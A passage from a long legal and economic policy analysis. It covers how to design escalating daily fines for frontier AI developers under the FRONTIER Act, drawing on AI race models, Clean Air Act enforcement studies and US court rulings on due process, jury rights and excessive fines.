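*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead models teams that copy whichever strategy has been doing better. Careful teams pay for safety and move at normal speed, while careless ones move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. In a short race for a large prize, with careless teams moving 1.5 times as fast, carelessness tends to spread unless the chance of disaster is above 78%. The teams as a group would do better with caution whenever that chance is above 33%, so between 33% and 78% they need outside pressure to be careful.

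In the same model, if the chance of disaster is 50%, a fine would have to take about 56% of a careless winner's prize before caution began to spread. The fine has to be this large because a careless team beats every careful one it meets.

Han and colleagues later studied sanctions in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), where careful teams could slow down careless ones by giving up some of their own speed. The sanctions made the race safer when the risk was in the middle range. When the risk was low, they held back useful innovation, and rewarding careful teams worked better. A fine only costs a developer money, whereas an order to suspend a model delays the developer in the race, which is a reason to pair daily fines with such orders.

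The finding about overregulation is weaker for frontier AI, because in the model a careless team that causes a disaster loses its winnings and no one else loses anything. If the public would suffer too, society needs caution at much lower levels of risk.

Both models also overstate the incentive to race because they assume a single large prize. Anthropic and OpenAI each increased their revenue by nearly half in the same quarter, so coming second can still pay very well. Where that is true, an early release gains a developer less, and a moderate fine is a stronger deterrent. But developers who expect one company to reach superintelligence first and benefit enormously would behave more like the teams in the models.

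### Whether a fine could bind every rival

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause fits the idea that developers dislike slowing down alone. Critics cited the decision in a statement reported in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A company that pauses alone loses customers and its lead, and it cannot make its rivals stop.

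In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all labs accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. This suggests at least some developers would accept restraint if it applied to their competitors too. The proposal was also easy to make, since OpenAI gives up nothing until the others agree.

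*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han et al., 2022) offers some support for this route. In its model, teams can choose to sign a binding safety agreement, and their peers or an institution punish only those that sign and then break it. This avoided the overregulation that came from punishing all risky behaviour. A statute could similarly attach daily fines to limits that developers have negotiated among themselves.

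The limits would have to be measurable, though, or nobody could count the days a developer exceeded them. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

A US statute would reach every developer that sells to American customers in volume, including the companies that compete most intensely. Fines would be much harder to collect from a Chinese lab that publishes its model weights for free and has no American assets. Size thresholds also leave a gap within the US, because under the FRONTIER Act a fast-growing developer with little revenue can compete with Anthropic while having fewer duties. Such a company may also be the most willing to take risks, because it has less to lose.

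### Rich companies that depend on investors

The deterrence condition compares the expected fine with the gain from breaking the rule. It doesn't include the company's wealth, so a fine can deter even a very rich company. A company that would gain $2 million by breaking a rule and expects to pay $3 million in fines is better off obeying, whether it has $10 million in the bank or $100 billion.

Wealth still matters in practice. Richer developers usually have more customers, so the same violation earns them more. They can also pay fines for longer. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to pay $1 million a day for about 400 years or $20 million a day for 20. It could survive such fines without stopping the violation, so they would make it stop only if they exceeded what it gained by continuing.

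A poor developer can be harder to deter than a rich one. A company that cannot pay a $500 million fine treats it the same as a $5 billion one, since both mean bankruptcy. A start-up close to running out of money might gamble on an unsafe release because a large fine would only bankrupt it sooner. A rich developer has assets to lose, and the regulator can collect from it. The law should consider the finances of the whole corporate group so that a company cannot shield its assets by holding them elsewhere in the group. Dean Dairy objected that the trial judge had considered its parent company's finances, but the penalty stood.

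Anthropic and OpenAI also spend more than they earn. A fine of $10 million a day throughout the third quarter would have totaled $920 million and raised Anthropic's operating loss from $567 million to about $1.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so the same fine would have increased it by only 8%. Investors who accept losses on that scale may not notice the fine. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes a report that the company "remains far off from profitability", yet OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

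A fine could be a stronger deterrent for a developer that depends on investors if they learned something new from it. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and set aside up to 20% of them for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). At that valuation, a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $15 billion, as much as 1,500 days of fines at $10 million a day. Investors might react that way if they took a daily fine as a sign that the government was about to suspend the company's best model.

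Experience with polluters gives little reason to count on reputational damage. Atkinson cites 2005 research by Karpoff and colleagues that found companies suffer no meaningful loss of reputation when they break environmental rules. Buyers of copper or electricity rarely care how the seller treats a river. A business that gives AI agents access to its systems has more reason to care whether the developer skipped a safety test. The effect could therefore be larger in AI, but nobody has measured it.

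Heavy spending also makes violations more tempting. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. A developer with commitments that large needs new products to sell, and each month of delay is expensive. The same financial pressure makes a fine more painful and breaking the rule more profitable, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### Harm that no fine can match

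A fine based on the developer's gain can be far smaller than the harm. The EPA panel imagined a company that fails to install a $100 safety valve and spills 10,000 gallons of oil on a sensitive coast. A penalty based on the $100 saved would be ridiculously small. The alternative from economics is to set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of punishment.

For rules meant to prevent accidents, the panel recommended charging for the harm a company could have expected, because the actual harm depends on luck. If skipping a test raises the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million. If it raises the chance by one in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion. Anthropic could pay either amount, but nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, or whether both are far off.

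Fining a developer only after a disaster would not work. A $1 trillion fine is almost seven times the money that Anthropic had available, and shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so they would not bear any harm beyond that. A fine paid to the Treasury would not help the people killed, and if the disaster killed millions, there might be no functioning court to impose it.

Daily fines can therefore work only before the harm occurs, by making it cheaper to run the test or fix the containment than to go without. That is a reason to fine the developer from the first day a precaution is missing, even if nothing has gone wrong. When the danger is immediate and the developer stands to gain billions, the regulator also needs the power to stop the model.

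## Deciding how steeply the fine should rise

A month's head start might gain a developer $26 million or $1.7 billion, so any fixed daily fine could turn out far too low. A rising fine can avoid this problem because it keeps growing until it exceeds the company's gain. The economists who developed the theory of escalation were instead studying how regulators who seldom impose fines, and keep them small, can still get companies to obey.

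### Going easy on the first violation

In Winston Harrington's 1988 model, a regulator sorts plants into a lenient group and a strict group, which gets more inspections and larger fines. A plant that an inspector catches violating in the lenient group can land in the strict one, and it gets back by passing an inspection. Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*, gives a version with formulas. A plant in the strict group will comply as long as compliance costs it less per period than

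L = P₂F₂ + βP₂(P₂F₂ − P₁F₁) / (1 − β(1 − P₁u))

P₁ and F₁ are the chance of inspection and the fine in the lenient group, and P₂ and F₂ are the same for the strict group. u is the chance that a plant caught in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and β is what a dollar next period is worth to the plant today. The first term is the fine the plant expects this period if it violates. The rest is the value of its chance to get back to the lenient group.

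Suppose plants in the lenient group face a 10% yearly chance of inspection and a $100,000 fine, while those in the strict group face a 50% chance and a $200,000 fine. Every plant caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict group, and the discount factor β is 0.95. A plant in the strict group expects to pay $100,000 a year in fines if it violates, yet it will spend up to about $395,000 a year to comply. Economists call this extra effect enforcement leverage.

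This leverage still leaves long periods of violation. A plant that must spend $300,000 a year to comply does so only while it is in the strict group. In the lenient group it expects to pay $10,000 a year in fines, so it violates. On average it violates for ten years before an inspector catches it and then complies for two, so it complies about a sixth of the time. That is a lot of compliance for a few small fines, and it may be enough when the hazard is a leaky valve.

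Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png formalized a related idea, marginal deterrence, in 1994. If the fine for a small violation is the same as for a large one, it gives a company that has already committed the small one no reason to avoid the large one. The FRONTIER Act allows for marginal deterrence, since a developer that owes $1 million a day for an ordinary breach still risks $10 million a day if it ignores an emergency order. A cap on the total fine would remove the incentive to stop once the developer reached it, because further days of violation would add nothing to the fine. A cap on the daily rate does not have this problem.

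Regulators have practical reasons to prefer escalation. Imposing fines takes staff time and brings appeals and political pressure, and the EPA would lose support for the Clean Air Act if it bankrupted plants over small infractions. If the threat of a larger fine works, the regulator never has to impose it. Escalation also helps when the regulator cannot tell which plants can comply cheaply. Blundell and colleagues explain that plants with low compliance costs may fix their problems when fines are still small, whereas plants with high costs wait until the fines grow.

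Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs. When Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on people in a laboratory, compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation of why firms obey despite small fines, in which the regulator tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

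### What the Clean Air Act simulations found

The EPA classifies serious or repeat violators of the Clean Air Act as high priority violators. In 2011, someone at a large Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the pressure caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The refinery became a high priority violator. When it had a smaller release the next year, it paid twice as much as it had for similar releases in the past. The extra inspections and higher fines continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and it left the status in 2013.

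Blundell and colleagues studied 107,705 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013. Plants complied in 95.6% of the more than 2.3 million quarterly observations, and only 4.2% of plants were ever high priority violators. Fines for high priority violators averaged about 13 times those for regular violators, although the pollution damage was only 1.7 times as large. A plant cannot leave high priority status until it has fixed every outstanding violation, including ones too minor to have put it there.

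Nobody observes directly what compliance costs a plant, so the researchers inferred it from when plants invested in pollution control. A plant that invests can expect fewer inspections and smaller fines afterwards. If it invests when this would save it $450,000 in fines but not when it would save $300,000, the investment must cost it something in between. The researchers calculated how plants with many different costs would behave, then looked for the mix of plants that best matched the data. For the most common type, 44% of plants, an investment was as costly as a $450,000 fine and an inspection as costly as a $37,400 fine. A quarter in priority status cost such a plant another $5,600. (These are equivalents in fines, and a dollar of fines probably costs a plant more than a dollar once it has paid its lawyers. A comparison with survey data on equipment spending suggests about $2.40.)

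They then changed the fines in the model and let the simulated plants respond.

| Simulated fines | Plants in priority status | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating, as in practice | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same for all violators, total fines unchanged | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Same for all violators, total damage unchanged | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
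| Priority violators' fines doubled | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |

In simulations, removing escalation while keeping total fines the same raised pollution damage by 164%. Keeping damage at its old level without escalation required 519% more in fines. No regulator has dropped escalation to see what would happen. The simulations also removed the burden of priority status itself, so the figures reflect more than the change in fines. The simulations also assume that plants correctly predict how the EPA will treat them, and the estimate of damage without escalation has a wide margin of error.

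The last row of the table matters most for a drafter choosing a slope. Fines for priority violators were already 13 times as high as those for regular violators, and doubling them cut damage by only 3.3% while raising total fines by 13%.

Escalation also reduced damage by the smallest percentage at utilities, which did by far the most damage per plant of the three industries that the researchers examined separately. Removing escalation while keeping total fines the same raised damage by 122% at utilities and by about 300% in mining.

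### Higher fines for priority violators in Florida

Florida provides evidence from a real change in policy. In June 2012 an EPA review found that the state's environmental agency was penalizing high priority violators too lightly. Florida then raised fines on those plants and inspected them somewhat more often, but hardly changed its treatment of ordinary violators. Blundell compared Florida's manufacturing plants with those in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina. A second comparison used plants from anywhere outside Florida that were in the same industry and similar in age, local air quality and amount of nearby manufacturing.

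The share of plants in compliance rose by 0.4 percentage points more in Florida than in the nearby states, and by 2.2 points more than among the matched plants. These average gains are small because most plants already complied. Compared with the nearby states, noncompliance fell by 43% among Florida plants with a record of ordinary violations and by 31% among former priority violators. Emissions of common air pollutants fell by about 31% across Florida plants with emissions data, but by only 11.5% at former priority violators, a drop that could be due to chance.

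Plants that had never been in priority status improved too, as Blundell had predicted from an adapted version of Harrington's model. Their operators may have wanted to stay out of that status. But compliance had risen by mid-2013, whereas average fines on priority violators did not rise until 2014. Blundell attributes the lag to the time it takes to impose a fine. At least one company had noticed the change by then, since it described air rules as "increasingly stringent" in its 2013 annual report after a fine four times its previous one. Extra inspections, which started in 2013, could also explain some of the improvement. The difference between the change in Florida's fines and the change elsewhere was also not statistically significant.

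Blundell acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of steeper escalation from that of higher fines in general. Plants that seemed costlier to clean up responded more, as the theory predicts, though most of those differences were only weakly significant. In one of these comparisons, Florida plants whose owners also had factories in other states improved less than the rest, perhaps because the owners could shift pollution elsewhere. That difference matters for companies that can move work around.

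### Why frequent violators may be the wrong target

A study of water pollution seems to point the other way. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, followed 1,001 large industrial plants in 29 states from 2000 to 2006. About a fifth were frequent violators, meaning they had at least four months of serious violations. These plants were in serious violation in 13% of months and paid an average of $3,076 per violation, compared with 0.4% of months and $498 for the other plants.

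Shimshack and Ward studied how plants responded to the threat of a fine, using each state's recent fines on other plants to predict what a violator would expect to pay. Their estimates imply that preventing one more violation takes about $32,000 in additional fines for frequent violators, compared with about $3,000 for infrequent ones. An additional dollar of fines therefore deters about ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at infrequent violators.

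Frequent violators responded to the threat of higher fines, and in absolute terms they cut their violations by more than the others did. But the regulator has to carry out the threat often, because a frequent violator breaks its limits about once every eight months, so a higher fine means more frequent and more expensive cases. The regulator can threaten an infrequent violator with a larger fine and almost never have to impose it, since that violator breaks its limits only about once every 20 years.

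These findings are compatible. Blundell and colleagues compared escalation with no escalation. Shimshack and Ward started from a system in which frequent violators already paid six times as much per violation, and asked where the next dollar of fines would do the most good. A steep increase can be far better than none even if the existing increase is already steep enough. The small effect of doubling priority violators' fines is consistent with this.

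An air polluter can often end its violations, and so its fines, by buying equipment. Water treatment depends on daily operation, so a badly run plant may keep violating and the regulator has to keep fining it.

Shimshack and Ward's calculation assumes that each group responds only to its own fines, so it also leaves out part of the purpose of escalation. It does not count frequent violators that clean up to earn lighter treatment, which is the source of the extra deterrence in Harrington's model, or plants that obey to avoid being treated as frequent violators. The Florida results suggest that there are some such plants. Shimshack and Ward argue that regulators overlook the downside of going very easy on infrequent violators in order to be very hard on frequent ones, but they do not propose fining both groups equally.

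### From a company's record to a daily rate

None of these studies tested a fine that rises each day. The EPA instead raises penalties for plants in priority status, which a plant enters after a serious or repeated violation and may keep for many quarters. In Blundell's data, manufacturing plants in priority status were also inspected more often, averaging 1.12 inspections a quarter compared with 0.27 for ordinary violators. The inspections may matter as much as the higher penalties. *Regulation enforcement* (2022), a study of mine safety, found no improvement when only penalties rose, but accidents fell once inspections also became more frequent.

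Harrington's argument also depends on a long series of small decisions, in which the regulator can tolerate violations early on. A frontier developer makes only a few decisions a year that could do great harm, and some of them, such as releasing a dangerous model's weights, are irreversible.

Shimshack and Ward's reasoning supports a high opening rate for violations that could do such harm. If developers seldom break the most important rules, a regulator can threaten very large fines and seldom have to impose them. But officials might be unwilling to impose a very large fine on a first offender. China's inspectors often avoided imposing even a modest daily fine. A statute could reduce that problem by making the opening rate a minimum, though officials could still decline to bring a case or settle it for less.

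Escalation suits the decision to continue a violation much better, since a developer offering an untested model can reconsider every day. Fines can also rise from one violation to the next if the law counts a company's whole record. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) studied 7,379 plants in Texas, where the state scores both the plant and its owner and uses the scores to choose whom to inspect. The paper simulated extra inspections at companies with several plants. Targeting inspections by the owner's record made the social cost of violations 76% lower than the same number of untargeted inspections did. Targeting by the plant's own record alone made it 55% lower.

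Most of the benefit came from owners taking more care at all their plants, because a violation at one brought more inspectors to the others. An AI law could copy this by raising the opening rate for a developer's second violation, even if it involves a different model or subsidiary. Otherwise a developer could pay the first-offence rate for each new model. Texas also reduces the weight of old violations to 75% of their original points after two years, 50% after three and 25% after four, so a company that behaves well can earn back a lighter rate.

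### Steps, straight lines, doubling and shares of revenue

The main schedules differ in how long a violator can keep profiting before the fine reaches the break-even rate. The company in the earlier example gains $2 million a day and expects to pay only 5% of its fines, so it breaks even at a fine of $40 million a day. If the opening rate is $1 million, the fine has to grow 40-fold to reach that level. In the table, the step schedule multiplies the opening rate by 10 on day 8 and by 50 on day 31, while the linear schedule adds the opening rate every day.

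| Shape | Rate on day 8 | Rate on day 30 | Day it reaches 40 times the opening rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 times | 10 times | 31 |
| Linear growth | 8 times | 30 times | 40 |
| Doubling daily | 128 times | About 537 million times | 7 |
| Fixed share of revenue | Unchanged | Unchanged | Never |

Steps are the easiest to explain, and a drafter can tie them to events, such as the regulator's notice or a missed deadline for fixing the problem. China's two-stage fine works this way. A date on which the fine jumps tenfold also gives a company's lawyers a definite deadline to show its board. But the company can plan around the jump by staying in violation until the day before. The drafter must also guess in advance how high the fine needs to go, and the parties will fight hard over any date worth tens of millions of dollars.

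Under linear growth, the fine rises a little each day without sudden jumps, so no single date is worth disputing and anyone can work out the total, but the fine grows slowly. A larger daily increase would speed it up, though the drafter might as well choose a higher opening rate instead.

Doubling the fine is the best approach when the developer's gain is unknown. The low and high estimates for a month's head start differed by a factor of about 60, a range that a fine doubling daily covers in six days. After that the fine soon becomes absurdly large, as Twitter's would have, so the schedule needs a cap on the daily rate. Daily doubling is also harsh on a developer that is trying to comply but does not yet know how to fix its model, or that honestly disputes the order. The fine could instead double every week, which would cover the same range in about six weeks.

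A fine set as a share of revenue stays in proportion to the company's size, but it does not escalate unless the law raises the share. The law can do this in steps, for example by charging 1% of daily revenue at first and 10% after a missed deadline. Revenue is a poor guide to what a company gains from unsafe conduct, though, and a start-up with a powerful model and few sales would owe almost nothing. A minimum dollar amount would prevent that.

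Any escalation comes too late if the company collects most of its gain at the start. The daily fine for releasing an untested model therefore has to start high enough to deter by itself, then rise once or twice if the developer refuses to withdraw the model. The fine for late paperwork can start low and double weekly up to a cap, because little is lost in the first few days. A developer that disobeys an emergency order should pay the maximum fine from the first day. That maximum should be well above the cap for ordinary breaches, so that a developer already paying the ordinary cap still has a reason to obey.

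The statute also needs a rule for when the rate resets. Without one, a developer could return to the opening rate by withdrawing a model on day 6 and offering it again on day 8. One solution is to resume the count where it stopped unless the developer has complied for a set period, perhaps a year. Under a doubling schedule, a developer that stopped after the fifth day would then start its next breach within that period at 32 times the opening rate.

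## Defending the fine in court

An escalating fine keeps rising while the developer argues in court that it owes nothing. Suppose the fine starts at $1 million a day and doubles weekly up to $64 million, and a judge takes ten weeks to decide whether the order behind it was lawful. A developer that disobeyed the order throughout and lost would owe about $2.2 billion, so even one with a good objection might drop it and comply. For more than a century, US courts have limited how far legislatures can use penalties to pressure companies into giving up such challenges.

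### Fines that grow while a company waits for a ruling

Minnesota capped railway rates in 1906 and 1907. Selling a single ticket above the legal price was a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of up to $5,000. Some fines in the new laws went as high as $10,000, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Ex parte Young*. A railway could test the laws only by finding employees willing to risk prison.

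In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that fines so large that a company dares not go to court are unconstitutional, because they have the same effect as forbidding it to go. The justices were especially concerned about laws whose validity depends on complicated technical facts, such as whether a railway could earn any return at the rates the law allowed. Whether an AI model poses an imminent danger also depends on complicated technical facts.

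Courts have since accepted very large fines if a company with reasonable grounds for its challenge can avoid them. Superfund, the US law on cleaning up hazardous waste, lets EPA order a company to clean a site. The company cannot challenge the order in court straight away. It can do the work and ask for its money back, or refuse and wait for EPA to sue. When General Electric challenged this system, refusing could cost up to $37,500 a day for as long as six years, or about $82 million, plus up to three times what EPA spent on the clean-up. General Electric had received at least 68 of these orders and argued that its only real option was to obey.

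The D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. Jackson* (2010) rejected that argument because the Superfund law has three safeguards. A company pays only if a federal court finds that the order was proper and that the company wilfully disobeyed it without sufficient cause, and the judge can still decide not to impose a fine. General Electric also complained that an order hurt its share price, brand and borrowing costs before any hearing. The court held that due process does not protect a company from the market's reaction. A developer that lost billions in market value after an emergency order would probably lose on the same ground. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *General Electric Co. v. Jackson*.

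In *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an Idaho couple could challenge an EPA order in court right away. The Sacketts had put dirt and rock on part of a small building lot, and EPA ordered them to restore it as a protected wetland. EPA refused them a hearing, and by the government's count they risked another $75,000 for each day they waited for it to sue. The ruling rests on a general statute about federal agencies, not the Constitution, so Congress can delay review by law, as it did for Superfund.

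### Who may impose the fine

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In Tull v. United States (1987), the Supreme Court held that a jury must decide whether a defendant owes a civil penalty, while a judge can set the amount. If each day is a separate violation, the jury probably also has to decide how many days the violation lasted. In Southern Union v. United States (2012), the Court held that a jury must find the number of days when a criminal fine depends on it.

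In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine someone for fraud in its in-house proceedings. The decision extended the jury right to many fines that agencies had imposed themselves, and many people expected other agencies to lose similar powers.

A U.S. Supreme Court decision in June 2026 showed how an agency can still set a fine. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the Court upheld the system by eight votes to one because neither company had been obliged to pay. If they had refused, the Justice Department would have had to sue and prove the whole case to a jury, which would have owed no deference to the FCC's findings. Justice Thomas dissented, pointing out that the FCC had ordered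 the companies to pay within 30 days.

An AI agency could use the same system for a daily fine. The fine could grow because the developer is still breaking a safety rule, provided that a jury later decides whether it was. Raising the fine because the developer ignored an earlier one would be legally risky, since the justices relied on the fact that the FCC had no way to punish nonpayment. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that Congress could copy the FCC model by ruling out interest and penalties for nonpayment, and by barring the agency from using an unpaid order against the company elsewhere. It also warns that the Justice Department may decline to sue. Congress could avoid relying on the department by letting the agency bring its own cases.

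*Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) notes that the Court relied partly on an explicit jury right in the FCC's statute, so a drafter should also state the jury right expressly.

### When the total is too large

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In United States v. Bajakajian (1998), the Supreme Court held that a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the seriousness of the offence. A traveller had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government wanted to keep it all. The Court ruled against the government because the money was lawful, the failure to report it had done little harm, and the sentencing guidelines would have allowed a fine of at most $5,000.

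The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines protects companies. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does, in a case about daily fines against Dami Hospitality, a motel company that had let its workers' compensation insurance lapse. The state noticed years later and billed the company $841,200. The judges held that courts should ask whether each day's fine is excessive, not whether the total is. Under that test, a large total from a long violation does not by itself make the fine unconstitutional.

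A steep schedule is easier to attack under the Colorado test than a flat fine. In the weekly doubling example, the developer owes $1 million on the first day and $64 million on the seventieth for the same breach. The government would have to explain why the breach is so much worse on the seventieth day. It could argue that by then the developer knew it was breaking the law, had received several warnings and was still profiting. A statute can make that argument easier by tying each increase to a notice or a missed deadline and by capping the daily amount.

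Courts have let governments collect large penalties from rich companies. In 1909, a year after the Minnesota railway case, the Supreme Court upheld $1,623,900 in daily fines against the Waters-Pierce Oil Company for violating Texas antitrust law. It noted that the company had more than $40 million in assets and had paid dividends of up to 700% a year. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, partly under the law the state is now using against OpenAI. California courts consider a defendant's ability to pay, and the penalty was less than half a percent of the company's net worth.

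These cases suggest that a developer's wealth would help the government defend a large fine, but the fine would still have to be connected to the offence. A $300 million fine for a harmless report that arrived 300 days late would be vulnerable to challenge. The same sum would be much easier to defend if the developer had made $200 million by selling an untested model. The FRONTIER Act's penalty clause for emergency orders lists no factors for the judge to consider. Listing the violator's gain, the danger and any good-faith effort to comply would give the government a record to defend on appeal.

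### Where the FRONTIER Act is open to attack

The fines for ordinary breaches raise few of these problems. Government lawyers have to sue, and the developer can dispute the facts before a jury. Days continue to count during the case, and the clause has no good-faith defence, but $1 million a day is only a maximum. A judge could impose a very small fine on a developer with a reasonable argument, and some courts have held that this kind of discretion is enough to satisfy due process.

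Emergency orders are harder to defend because the fine is ten times as high and the developer has fewer safeguards than a polluter has under Superfund. Wilfulness matters only for the criminal charge, and a judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The judge's discretion over the amount of the fine is the only one of the three Superfund safeguards that clearly remains.

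The Secretary of Commerce normally begins with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must justify the order and show the developer the information behind it, but can choose the hearing officer. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer that disobeyed for all 45 days could owe up to $450 million before a judge had considered whether its model was dangerous.

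The government could cite Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), in which the Supreme Court let inspectors stop dangerous mining before any hearing. The Secretary may also let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one. The bill then provides no clear way for a court to review the order, yet the Attorney General could still sue over the days the developer disobeyed it. The developer would have a strong argument that this denies it access to the courts, as Minnesota's penalties did to the railways. The bill could fix this with one sentence letting the developer contest a lapsed order when the government sues for the fine.

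Suing over a final order does not automatically suspend it, so the developer must still obey unless the judge intervenes. This is the usual rule for federal agencies, and it makes sense for a dangerous model. But the judge can suspend the order only after finding it unlawful, which is a weakness. Judges can usually pause an agency's order before then if the company is likely to win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm. Without that option, a developer with a strong case that kept its model running and then lost could owe $10 million for each day until the final ruling.

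**Expedited review in one court.** The bill sends challenges to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Congress often does this, and a legal challenge to that requirement would probably fail. The bill gives the court ten days to set a timetable but sets no deadline for the ruling. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, so it could expire before the court rules. The exception for constitutional claims may also let a developer start a second case in another court.

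When the Attorney General sues for the fine, the developer cannot argue that the final order was invalid. The jury could decide whether the developer kept the model running and for how long, but it would have to accept the Secretary's finding of imminent danger. The developer would argue that the FCC won only because a jury could reconsider everything. The government would reply that the order stops conduct rather than demanding money, much like an injunction, which a judge can issue without a jury.

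The government's argument seems stronger. In Yakus v. United States (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a wartime law that kept defendants from challenging price controls at their criminal trials, because they could have challenged the controls earlier in a special court. That reasoning depends on a real chance of earlier review, so any delay in the Washington court would weaken the government's argument.

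A civil suit to collect the fine is the easiest of the four provisions to defend, since the government gets no money until it wins in court. But the Attorney General may never sue, or may wait while the total grows. The Attorney General can also ask for an injunction, which the judge must grant if the developer has disobeyed the order or is about to. An injunction is likely to stop the conduct sooner than a suit for the fine.

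### Counting days during an appeal

A developer can always stop the fines from accumulating by obeying the rule while it appeals. The difficult case is a developer that continues its conduct and argues that the rule does not apply. US laws offer three ways to handle this case. In the table, the developer makes $5 million a day from a model it refuses to withdraw, the fine is $10 million a day, and the court takes 200 days to rule, so the developer makes $1 billion before the ruling.

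| Treatment of the fine | Existing US example | Fine if the developer loses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count pauses during a good-faith appeal | Workplace safety law, for failing to fix a hazard | Nothing for those 200 days | Gains $1 billion |
| The count continues, but a judge can waive the fine | Superfund | $2 billion, or nothing if waived | Loses $1 billion, or gains $1 billion |
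| The developer pays into an account first and gets a refund if it wins | Surface mining law | $2 billion, already paid | Loses $1 billion |

A pause protects a developer with a good-faith objection, but it also rewards any developer that profits from delay. Even a weak appeal would be worth $1 billion here. A good-faith test helps only a little, because a large company can pay lawyers to find a plausible argument.

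The possibility of a waiver lowers the expected penalty, just as a settlement discount does. Suppose the developer thinks it has a 60% chance of losing and, if it loses, a 70% chance that the judge refuses a waiver. Its expected fine is 42% of $2 billion, or $840 million, so it still gains by holding out. At $15 million a day, the expected fine would be $1.26 billion, and obeying during the appeal would be cheaper.

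Requiring payment first removes the benefit of delay and the risk that the developer cannot pay later. It hardly burdens a rich company with a good case, which gets its money back, but it could stop a start-up from appealing. It is also the riskiest choice legally, because forcing a developer to pay before it could reach a jury would invite a challenge. Appeals courts upheld the mining rule in the 1980s, but that was long before Jarkesy. In the FCC case, AT&T and Verizon had paid before appealing because everyone assumed they had to, and the Supreme Court declined to say whether that was correct.

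A pause would be safer if a developer that lost its appeal had to give up what it earned during the pause. On the same day as the FCC decision, the Supreme Court ruled against Ongkaruck Sripetch, a penny-stock trader who objected to surrendering $4.1 million. It held that a court can order a violator to hand over illegal profits even if the victims cannot show a measurable loss, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026). In the example, the developer would return its $1 billion and pay no penalty for having appealed, but it would keep any research lead.

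The best rule depends on the duty. For a disputed report or safety framework, the count of days can pause, because a developer cannot take back a published document if it wins. For an untested model on sale, the count should continue with a possible waiver, but the daily rate should stay where it was when the developer went to court. In the opening example, freezing the rate at $1 million would cut the total from $2.2 billion to $70 million. For an emergency order, the count should continue unless a judge suspends the order. The judge should be able to do so early and should have a deadline for the first ruling. With a 14-day deadline, a developer would risk at most $140 million before a judge considered its objection.

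## What polluters paid after negotiation

Few US environmental cases reach a contested ruling on the size of a fine. Almost every civil suit the federal government brings over air pollution from factories and power plants ends in a consent decree, a judge-approved settlement that sets the penalty and the repairs. The company typically pays a small fraction of the statutory maximum. This fraction is s in the deterrence condition, and the environmental record is the best guide to how small it can be.

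### From the daily maximum to EPA's figure

A court can fine a company up to $124,426 a day for each Clean Air Act violation, according to the eCFR. Congress originally set the maximum at $25,000, and EPA raises it for inflation. EPA did not raise it for 2026 because a gap in government funding left the White House budget office without an inflation figure for October 2025, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. A statute that links an AI fine to inflation should specify what happens when an inflation figure is missing.

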